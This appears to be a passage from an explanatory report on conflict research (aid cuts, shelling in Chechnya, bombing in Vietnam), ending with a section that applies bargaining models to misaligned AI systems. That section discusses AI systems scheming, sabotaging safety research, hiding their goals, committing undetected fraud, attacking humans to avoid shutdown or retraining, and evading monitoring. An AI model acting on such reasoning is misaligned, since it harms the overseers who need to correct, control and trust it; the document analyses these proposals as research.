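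Adding more countries doesn't solve this problem. The data contain thousands of country-years but only 36 annual harvests, and those harvests followed a slow rise and fall. Christian and Barrett shuffled the food aid among recipient countries, which should have destroyed any real effect, but the method still showed aid increasing conflict. They got the same result in simulated data in which they had made aid reduce conflict.

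Their critique first appeared in 2017, and a revised version appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 2024. It removes most of the support for Nunn and Qian's conclusion, but it doesn't show that food aid prevents conflict. The Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* points to a wider concern about instruments of this kind. Even if American harvests are unrelated to wars abroad, the countries that regularly receive food aid may differ from other countries in ways that are related to conflict.

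### What happened when American aid stopped

On 20 January 2025, the United States announced a pause in foreign aid, and within days it ordered almost all aid programmes to stop work. It later dissolved USAID, the agency that had distributed most of the aid. The cuts resulted from American politics rather than events in the recipient countries, so researchers could use them to study the effects of suddenly withdrawing aid.

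Aid was not assigned at random, so the studies compare the change in conflict in places that depended heavily on American aid with the change in places that depended on it less. For example, if conflict events rose from 20 to 30 in the first group and from 20 to 25 in the second, the estimated effect would be five events. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

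Graham compared areas within the same countries. *Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026) compared countries, and *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions by how much USAID money they had received. The Center for Global Development repeated an earlier version of the *Aid, Interrupted* analysis with more months of data and then applied it to regions.

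| Study | Places compared | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Graham | 115 aid-dependent areas and 163 others in 17 countries | 40% more conflict events in the first six months |
| Tan and colleagues | 44 African countries, split at the median for aid per person | No clear overall change, but 12% more battles at first |
| Rohner and colleagues | 870 African regions | 12.3% more conflict events over about ten months |
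| Center for Global Development | Over 700 regions in 49 African countries | About 5% more conflict events and deaths in 2025 |

Graham's estimate is the largest, partly because he compared areas where American aid had been worth at least 2% of local income with areas where it had been worth less than 1%. He published the plan for his main test before running it, so he could not choose the version that gave the most striking result.

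The 40% figure applies to an area with an average number of events, about 49 in six months, for which Graham calculates about 19 more. He measured events on a nearly logarithmic scale, so his coefficient of 0.4 implies an increase closer to 49%. Yet he estimates only 598 additional events across all the aid-dependent areas, or about five each, probably because most areas had far fewer events than the average. His count includes protests and riots as well as fighting.

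His measure of aid is also rough. He found locations for 55% of the relevant aid by value, and more than half of that information came from documents about where an organisation worked in general, not where it ran a particular project. If the resulting errors were random, they would make the effect look smaller than it was.

A more serious concern is that aid-dependent areas had been growing less violent relative to other areas before the cuts, so some of the increase could be a return to normal. When Graham allowed the trends to differ after the cuts by as much as they had before, the 95% interval for his coefficient ran from 0.016 to 0.801, which barely excludes zero.

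Tan and colleagues' results are less clear than their abstract, which reports "a general increase in conflict". When they combined all types of conflict, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The rise in battles was significant only in the early months. Several months later, militia violence against civilians was 10 to 14% higher, but violence by rebels or state forces did not clearly change. They estimated effects separately for each month on nine measures of conflict, so a few significant results would be likely by chance, although the increases in neighbouring months make chance a weaker explanation.

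Rohner and colleagues compared many more places. Battles rose by 7.3% in the regions more exposed to the USAID cuts, and protests and riots rose by 6.8%, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026). In the 11 months before the cuts, conflict in these regions had not trended differently from conflict in less exposed ones.

Zia Mehrabi, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, reanalysed the data and was still not convinced. In *Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed*, he told Grist that the study covered too short a period and could not separate the effects of ending USAID from those of simultaneous cuts to other American funding. Austin Wright, one of Rohner's co-authors, acknowledged that the period was short and that the study used aid figures from Donald Trump's first term instead of the years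 just before the cuts. He said the team had run extensive checks on these points.

All four analyses found some increase in fighting, but they used the same source of conflict data, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Their results also differ on timing. Rohner and colleagues found that protests and riots rose first and the effect on battles grew over time, while Tan and colleagues found that battles rose first and then subsided, with no clear change in protests. Graham found that the overall effect was strongest at the start and no longer statistically significant after about six months.

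Graham thinks rebels attacked because the loss of aid made governments look weak. Rebels who expected the weakness to be temporary had a reason to strike before it passed, as in Powell's account of the commitment problem. This would explain why violence rose too quickly for rebel groups to have recruited many new members, and why it faded once rebels learned from fighting that the army was about as strong as before. But Graham reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, and he says his design can't prove it. Many aid projects also resumed after about five months, which could explain equally well why the violence faded.

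Rohner and colleagues emphasise lost income instead. When aid stops suddenly, people lose jobs and support, so they have less to lose by fighting. They argue that suddenly withdrawing aid does not simply reverse the effects of giving it. A project may attract attacks when it begins, and cancelling it may still leave people angrier or poorer than before. Germann and Sambanis found a similar danger in withdrawing autonomy, but the aid studies concern a foreign donor's decision and mostly measure violence in existing conflicts.

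The increases were smaller where institutions were stronger. Tan and colleagues found a lasting 15 to 20% rise in armed violence in countries with weak institutions, but in countries with strong ones the initial rise soon disappeared. Rohner and colleagues found smaller effects where limits on executive power were firmer. Besley and Persson had found that events that brought in more aid led to violence only where those limits were weak. Countries with weak institutions may therefore be vulnerable both when aid arrives and when it stops.

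## Natural experiments on state violence

Researchers want to know whether state violence that hits uninvolved people drives them to join the rebels. They cannot randomly choose which villages an army shells, so they study wars in which chance, or something close to it, affected where the shells and bombs fell.

### Selective and indiscriminate force

Under a distinction Stathis Kalyvas drew in 2006, force is selective when a government targets people because it suspects them individually, as when soldiers arrest a man whom neighbours have named as a rebel courier. It is indiscriminate when the government targets people for something they share with others, such as the village they live in. Shelling one village and sparing the next is therefore indiscriminate, even if the army has good evidence that the first shelters rebels.

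Selective force gives people a reason to stay out of a rebellion. If, for example, the government kills 20% of rebels and 1% of other villagers each year, joining the rebels is very dangerous. Shelling the whole village instead might kill 10% of ordinary villagers but only 8% of rebels, who have lookouts and hiding places. Joining would then make a villager slightly safer, and people who have lost relatives may also want revenge.

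Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, describes how indiscriminate violence could instead reduce insurgent attacks. Villagers may blame the rebels for drawing fire and press them to stop, and rebels who depend on those villagers for food and shelter may have to agree. Villagers would have to act together for this to work, because one villager can't stop the shelling by staying neutral. Violence on a larger scale can also empty the countryside, leaving rebels with nobody to tax or recruit.

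Simple before-and-after counts can't show whether state violence provokes or suppresses rebellion. After German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in 1941, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall points out that existing bands had split in two because German violence made it too dangerous to gather in large groups, so the increase doesn't show that more people joined.

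### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between June 2000 and December 2005. They killed at least 265 people. He matched each shelled village with one that wasn't shelled but was similar in features such as population, altitude, poverty and recent rebel attacks. He compared the average number of rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

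| | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar unshelled villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the unshelled ones, a difference equal to 24% of their earlier level. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 40%. The rebels don't seem to have moved to neighbouring villages, since attacks there fell by similar amounts whether the village nearby had been shelled or not.

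The result depends on the shelling having been close to random. About 71% of the strikes came from a base that used "harassment and interdiction" fire, a Soviet and Russian practice of shelling at random times to make movement dangerous. Lyall attributes the rest mainly to drunken soldiers and accidents at a second base. He cites prosecutions and witnesses, and shows that strikes were spread evenly over the week and that the characteristics of villages barely predicted which ones were hit.

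But random timing does not imply random targets. Gunners who fire at unpredictable hours may still aim at the valleys they consider hostile. A writer on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, doubted that this type of fire is random. With only 73 shelled places and 74 unshelled ones, the tests could miss moderate differences between the two groups. Lyall says the Russians may have had private information about particular villages, which is why he matched shelled villages with unshelled ones. An earlier version of the study was subtitled "Evidence from a Natural Experiment", but the published article drops that label, and Lyall concedes in a note that matching takes the design outside that framework.

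The matching makes the finding credible for similar villages, but it can't remove differences that only Russian officers knew about. Fewer recorded attacks might also mean that fewer people were left to report them.

Ninety days is a short time to look for revenge. Lyall found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks, and that a longer window would probably add few first attacks. But this doesn't rule out a teenager joining the rebels two years later, or fighting in another district. Lyall also warns against using his results to predict how a war will end.

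### Bombing in Vietnam

American aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas 2011) examines how the bombing affected the government's control of more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. American advisers had rated each hamlet from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full control by the communist Viet Cong).

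Pilots bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be poor evidence of bombing's effect. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Among those under full Viet Cong control that month, 74% of the hamlets bombed in September were still under it in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed in September. When they matched hamlets on wealth, terrain, population and control of the surrounding district, bombing still raised the chance of staying under full Viet Cong control by about 13 percentage points.

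The Americans may still have bombed places where they expected the Viet Cong to advance. To deal with this, Kocher and colleagues used control in July and August as an instrument for bombing in September, while holding September's rating constant. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object that past control probably also affects later control in ways other than through bombing. For example, a hamlet rated 4, 4 and 3 in July, August and September is more likely to be back at 4 by December than one rated 2, 2 and 3 is to reach 4, even if neither is bombed.

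The size of the estimates supports the objection. In one version, any bombing moves a hamlet 9.2 points towards the Viet Cong, on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. The matched comparison is more believable, although it can't correct for threats that the advisers didn't record.

#### An accident of rounding

Dell and Querubin used a better source of chance variation. From 1970, a military computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5 and printed it rounded to the nearest whole number. The printed score was one of several factors Air Force planners used to decide where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 3.49 would appear as a 3, and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, though the two were almost equally secure. Hamlets just below a cut-off were significantly more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

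This is the same kind of comparison that Crost and his co-authors made at the poverty threshold in the Philippines. Hamlets on either side of a cut-off were alike beforehand. In a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them, falling below a cut-off had no effect. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that commanders used the score systematically to place ground troops. They estimated the effect of moving a hamlet from no bombing to the average amount in their sample.

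| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch was active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collected taxes | −25 |
| Residents had access to primary school | −16 |
| Residents took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

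These effects are large relative to the 38% of observations that had a guerrilla squad. The damage could also compound, because worse security lowered a hamlet's next score and made further bombing more likely. Effects on nearby villages were limited and tended to go in the same direction, so the Viet Cong had not simply moved in from neighboring villages.

The estimates apply to hamlets whose scores were close enough to a cut-off for rounding to matter. They don't measure the effect of bombing in places that planners would have bombed or spared regardless of the computer's output.

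#### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The US Marines on one side placed soldiers in communities and tried to win support with development projects, while the US Army on the other relied on heavy firepower and on raids to find and destroy insurgents.

Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had more of the public services that the Marines had focused on, fewer Viet Cong attacks and a smaller Viet Cong presence than hamlets just outside it. People there also thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Hamlets on either side of the boundary had similar geography and had earlier seen similar levels of Viet Cong attacks, and the soldiers in the two regions had similar scores on the military's entrance test.

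Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing repression with accommodation, but the Marines supplied both services and armed protection. The aid experiments suggest that services work best where troops already provide security, so comparing the two sides of the boundary can't show what services alone would have achieved. It also can't show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war, as Dell and Querubin acknowledge.

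### Why the two wars might differ

Kocher and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lyall's partly because they measured rebel control and he measured attacks. Rebels who fully control a village have no need to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks could mean that they have taken it over. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing in Vietnam increased both attacks and Viet Cong control.

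They also suggest that Chechen rebels were easier for villagers to influence. Chechen groups were mostly small and organised by village, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam. The aid programme in Afghanistan similarly had better results where insurgents depended on local people. The explanation is plausible, but the two wars differed in many other ways, including the amount of explosive used, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

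### The threshold claim

The effect of repression may also depend on how much of it a government uses. In *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, Yuri Zhukov models a government and rebels who each try to make it dangerous to support the other side. Civilians want above all to survive, so they support whichever side is safer. A side with poor information hits fewer of its real opponents and has to use more violence to match the other.

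For example, suppose three quarters of rebel attacks hit supporters of the government, but a quarter of government operations hit supporters of the rebels. The government then needs three operations to match each attack. If the rebels can carry out at most 20 attacks a month, they can keep up until the government reaches 60 operations. Up to that point, more repression brings more rebel violence. Beyond it, supporting the rebels becomes more dangerous than supporting the government, recruits stop coming and the rebellion shrinks. If better intelligence lets the government hit rebel supporters in half of its operations, the threshold falls to 30.

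Zhukov tested how rebel attacks vary with the number of government operations, using monthly data on 14 Chechen districts from 2000 to 2012. With a curved model, he estimated fewer than one rebel attack in the month after no operations, 18 after 100 operations and fewer than one after 250. In a second model, which allows a sudden break, the estimated threshold is 187 operations a month.

The rising part of the curve has much more evidence than the falling part. The average district had 17 operations a month, so very few observations come near the threshold. The second model also predicts 297 rebel attacks just before the break, although no district ever had more than 64 in a month. An arrest and an air strike each count as one operation in the data, so the figure of 187 operations does not measure how many people the government killed.

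The Chechen results are also hard to reconcile with Lyall's. Zhukov's curve implies that when there are already 17 operations a month, one more should increase rebel attacks, while Lyall found that a single strike reduced them in the same region during many of the same years. Shelling may have a different effect from arrests and sweeps, or the rising part of the curve may partly reflect selection.

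Zhukov then repeated the analysis for 71 countries using four datasets. In 60% to 96% of countries, depending on the dataset and model, rebel violence first rose and then fell as repression increased. Part of this pattern could arise without deterrence. Fighting often comes in waves, and the heaviest repression tends to fall near the peaks, so rebel violence would usually be lower a month later whatever the government did. Zhukov says the models for the 71 countries control less rigorously than those for Chechnya for differences between places with more and less repression.

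He concludes from his model that governments face a choice "between inaction and mass murder". They can escape this choice by lowering the threshold with secret police, censorship and limits on travel, but then they have to keep those controls in place. In his data, governments with many secret police agencies reached the threshold at lower levels of violence.

The choice looks this stark partly because the model rules out concessions from the start. It assumes that bargaining has already failed and that fear influences civilians more than anything a government could offer them.

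### From villages to a whole country

Comparing villages can hide an effect that reaches all of them. Suppose news of the shelling angers people throughout a region and adds one attack in every village, while the shelling itself prevents half an attack in each village it hits. Attacks would rise by 0.5 in shelled villages and by 1 in the others. A researcher would report that shelling reduced attacks by 0.5, although every village had become more violent. In Chechnya, attacks also fell slightly in the unshelled villages, but this doesn't rule out such an effect, because many other things were changing there at the time.

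The error can also run the other way if bombing strengthens the Viet Cong in the hamlets it hits but destroys supplies they need elsewhere. In late 1969, the South Vietnamese government was gaining hamlets nationally even as bombing reduced its support in the places that were hit. By 1971 it controlled most hamlets, but it lost the war in 1975 to an invasion by the North Vietnamese army.

All of these studies also start with a war already under way, and Zhukov explicitly sets aside why rebellions begin. The Chechen and Vietnamese data therefore can't show whether repression prevents a rebellion or starts one. Its effect may differ before a war, since Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues found that ethnic killings made conflict more likely only for groups that had not fought before. Their study is more exposed to selection bias than the comparison at the rounding cut-offs, but it does measure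 the outbreak of conflict.

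## What the evidence says about bargains with AI systems

Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner can retrain it, switch it off or delete it, and nobody has to keep a promise to it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this will make conflict likely once misaligned AI systems, meaning those with goals that humans don't want, can carry out long-term plans. They focus mainly on systems of moderate power, which humans couldn't reliably control but which wouldn't be certain to defeat them.

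### From attack to trade

They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans attack by shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI system attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI system attacks | AI system holds back |
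|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is worth more than holding back, whatever the other side does. It is worth 1,000 rather than nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side holds back. Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't change this, because the system already expects humans to destroy it.

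A bare protection, such as a right against deletion, might help a little. Humans could still make the system work for them, but they would have to treat it better. If the protection shifts 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to the system, the system gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. But the system needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. If humans had only 3,999 to divide, no protection could satisfy both. Humans also lose whatever the system gains from the protection, so the system has good reason to expect them to take it back.

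Trade can benefit both humans and AI systems. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans provide computing power in return for a new vaccine. Without a court, either side could take what it was promised and give nothing back. If a court awards damages for cheating, both do better by keeping the bargain, and each receives a payoff of 3. That is tiny compared with the 5,000 from an attack, but an attack ends the trading, while two sides that keep their bargains can trade again. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001. The AI system also needs property rights, so that it can keep what it earns, and the right to sue for harm, so that nobody can set the terms by threatening to destroy it.

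The most direct contract would be a promise not to fight. Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce one, because the winner could leave no working court and nobody to sue. They reply that courts need to enforce only the small bargains, because the prospect of many more of them gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

This reply doesn't fully solve the commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans might attack early if they expected AI systems to grow stronger, but they say trade avoids this trap because both sides gain from it. In the earlier model of disarmament, both sides also gained from peace, but rebels who expected to be much weaker later still fought. Trade has an advantage over a promised share of power, because each side receives something in every exchange and never has to hand over everything at once. But it doesn't protect a side that expects the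 other to become strong enough to take everything later.

### How patient the traders must be

The figure of 1,667 trades depends on valuing a payoff far in the future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later payoffs would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But more trades can make up for discounting only if both sides are very patient. If each side values the next round's payoff at δ times this round's, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each, which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

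| Value of the next round's payoff (δ) | Value of endless trade | Trades needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never passes it |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never passes it |

The less often the two sides trade, the more a system must value future payoffs to prefer trade. With one trade a day, it could value next year's payoffs at just over 80% of this year's and still prefer trade. With one trade a month, it would have to value them at over 99%.

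The risk that trade will stop has the same effect as impatience. A perfectly patient system might trade once a month and think there is a 1% chance each year that humans will repeal its rights. It would then expect trade to be worth about 3,600, so it would do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein say they invented the payoffs, and real trades might be worth far more. But the result depends on how much each trade is worth relative to what an attack could win, and nobody knows that ratio.

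Peace looks easier to sustain in their appendix because the payoffs are different. Each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so three trades are worth more than an attack without discounting. Endless trade is worth more than an attack if the discount factor δ is above 0.6.

Like the main model, the appendix also depends on the unusual assumption that an attacker's payoff replaces everything it earned earlier. A system that traded twice and then attacked would therefore end with 10, less than the 12 it would get from trading three times. If it kept its earlier gains, it would end with 18. Both sides would then plan to attack in the last round, which would give them a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in another footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

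Even very valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will attack, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, so trade has to be worth more than 6,000 to be the better choice. In the appendix, trading and attacking have equal average payoffs under this test, although Salib and Goldstein say that it favours trade.

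They recommend granting the rights early, while humans can still take the systems' labour for nothing, because giving that up would show that humans intend to cooperate. An early grant would also be less likely to look like weakness, because humans would still be clearly stronger.

### Trade and peace among humans

Salib and Goldstein cite three studies as evidence that trade reduces violence. Saumitra Jha found in 2013 that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a 2019 experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. John Oneal and Bruce Russett's 1999 study linked economic interdependence between countries to less conflict. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies associating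 trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

None of these studies examines a government that gave rights to a group because it feared a revolt. The Indian study covers violence between communities. Trading countries keep their own armies, so they don't have to rely on each other's laws for protection. Comparisons of cities or countries also face a selection problem, because people may trade more with neighbours they already trust.

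The experiment avoids that problem, but it measured how citizens of an established state voted. It is therefore stronger evidence that trade could make humans more willing to keep a bargain than that trade could make an AI system less willing to attack.

Research on rebellion has not isolated the effect of the right to own property and make contracts. Goldstone and colleagues' measure of discrimination combined its political and economic forms, and Jakobsen and de Soysa's measure of repression combined social, political and economic rights. The data on ethnic groups mainly record who holds political power.

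Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about political rights for AI systems. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts even though they can't vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. But many of them can leave or ask another government for help.

A historical case in one of their footnotes is less encouraging. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, but the king and nobility could do little to stop the Church. The Inquisition gained from the seizures even though the country as a whole lost.

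### If human labour loses its value

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that, because of comparative advantage, humans could still find work even if AI systems became better than them at everything. They imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay humans to maintain its servers, because steering a repair robot would use computing time that it could spend finding primes. But if it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the energy that humans need to survive.

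The danger could begin before human labour became worthless. Suppose a system expects to make only 1,000 more useful trades. Those trades are worth 3,000 in total and an attack is worth 5,000, so the system would gain more by attacking now.

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, argues that if many AI systems own property, each has a reason to defend property rights in general, because a system that helped to rob humans might be robbed next. This argument doesn't depend on human labour. Assadi compares the situation to that of Alaska, whose private and state wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, but doing so would make every owner in the country feel less safe.

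Assadi also thinks that property rights would encourage companies to solve misalignment. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only from systems that chose to repay it. Salib and Goldstein take the degree of misalignment as given.

The argument fails if one AI system becomes far more powerful than everyone else, since no other owner could threaten it. Assadi puts the chance of a very rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5–10%. The argument also fails if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they agree to respect only one another's property.

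The history Assadi cites suggests that the last of these is a serious risk. The United States took land from the Cherokees and other peoples with whom it had made treaties. According to *The case for AI property rights*, this made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and made later wars worse. But these consequences didn't protect the Cherokees, and white Americans could still rely on their own property rights. Assadi expects AI systems to be less likely to draw such a line between themselves and humans if they develop gradually and work alongside humans in the same organisations.

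Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* cites Matthew Barnett's broader case for giving AI systems legal freedom. He argues that a system with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to hide them, but one that can own itself and make contracts could state them openly and bargain. One objection is that the system might get even more by using its new rights while also secretly breaking the law.

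Whether an AI system with rights would obey the law depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose lawful trade is worth 100 to a system, trade combined with fraud is worth 150, and a system caught cheating loses everything. If humans detect 40% of frauds, cheating is worth 90 on average, so the system obeys the law. If they detect only 20%, cheating is worth 120, so it cheats. Giving the system rights it could lose therefore deters fraud only if humans also detect enough of it.

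### Deals with weaker systems

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a narrower bargain with early systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system might be sabotaging safety research. In exchange for payment, it could admit this, stop, and reveal security weaknesses that a later, more dangerous system could exploit.

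AI systems can't own money, so the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. The system could spend some of the money once humans had confirmed some of the help it gave. Most of the money would probably stay invested until humans had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its promises. The system might accept this deal because it expects more advanced systems to replace it, and those systems may have no reason to share anything with it.

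Redwood Research uses Fearon's account of war to explain how negotiations between a developer and an AI system could fail. A system that enters negotiations may reveal that it is misaligned, and the developer could then retrain it without compensating it. The system would therefore have no reason to negotiate until the developer made a believable promise about how it would use what it learned.

The plan resembles Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which moderates accept a government's offer and then help it defeat the extremists. It also has the same weakness, because humans no longer need the early system once it has revealed everything it knows. Some payment would have to come early, or the system would have to trust the trustees.

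In a comment on Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), Stephen Fowler warned that such deals could make blackmail more credible and lead researchers to favour the systems that were best at manipulating them. In reply to a related objection, Nardo said that the proposal covers only systems without a decisive advantage over humans, and suggested withholding control over large resources until humans were very secure. That would limit the danger, but the system would have to wait for a reward it might not receive.

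### How the proposals compare with human settlements

Evidence about human groups may not apply to AI systems. A developer can copy an AI system, retrain it to accept worse terms and examine some of its internal workings. A government can't do any of these things to a rebel group. An AI system may also not care about its own survival, or may want something that no developer can offer. Researchers have no record of past AI rebellions from which to estimate how often a bargain prevents one. The conditions that helped settlements between governments and rebels last are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in proposed bargains with AI systems than for predicting whether those bargains will work.

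Peace settlements in Walter's data were more likely to last when an outside power guaranteed them. No outside power could guarantee a bargain between humans and AI systems, because humans run the courts, the police and the armies. A commenter on Nardo's proposal doubted that an AI system would expect fair treatment from human judges. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people with a record of keeping promises, rather than from any legal mechanism. Redwood Research's trustees would put some distance between the fund and the developer, but a government could still seize the fund. South Africa's settlement relied on domestic courts instead of an outside guarantor, but white South Africans also had leverage because they owned much of the economy.

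That kind of remaining power makes a promise easier to believe. Property would give an AI system some of it, but Salib and Goldstein would deny systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also consider banning them from buying weapons or political influence. These limits make humans safer but leave the system less able to defend its rights. Trade eases this conflict only if humans come to depend on what the systems sell. For the same reason, a system that reveals all its secrets under a limited deal is in much the same position as rebels who disarm before the government has delivered anything.

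Each side also needs to know whether the other has kept its part of the bargain. Humans can check a reported security flaw within days, but they may not be able to tell whether a system has stopped sabotaging research. Redwood Research proposes keeping records and inspecting them later with better tools.

The AI system has a harder problem, because its developer controls much of what it sees. Mikhail Samin objected to Nardo's proposal on the grounds that a system couldn't tell a real contract from a fake one. Nardo replied that if a system could move freely around the internet, its developer would find it hard to fake everything it saw. But humans would also find such a system harder to monitor, so the freedom that lets it trust them could make it more dangerous.

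The evidence on ethnic groups that lost their autonomy suggests that revoking rights may be worse than never granting them. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights too early carries little risk, because humans would probably unite to override those rights if AI systems did something frightening. The possibility of an override makes the policy safer for humans but harder for AI systems to trust, because a system that had kept every contract could lose its rights over what another system did.

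An agreement can also fail because some AI systems are not part of it. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, which may be reasonable if they are copies with the same goals. If there were instead 20 independent systems, each with a 1% chance of preferring an attack, the chance that at least one would attack is 18%. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that private-law rights would not restrain a system so powerful that it had no need to trade. Those rights could even let a moderately powerful system use trade to become that powerful, which is why Salib and Goldstein want legal duties to come with them. A limited deal covers only the system that accepts it, so its value depends on whether that system's help is enough to stop the others.
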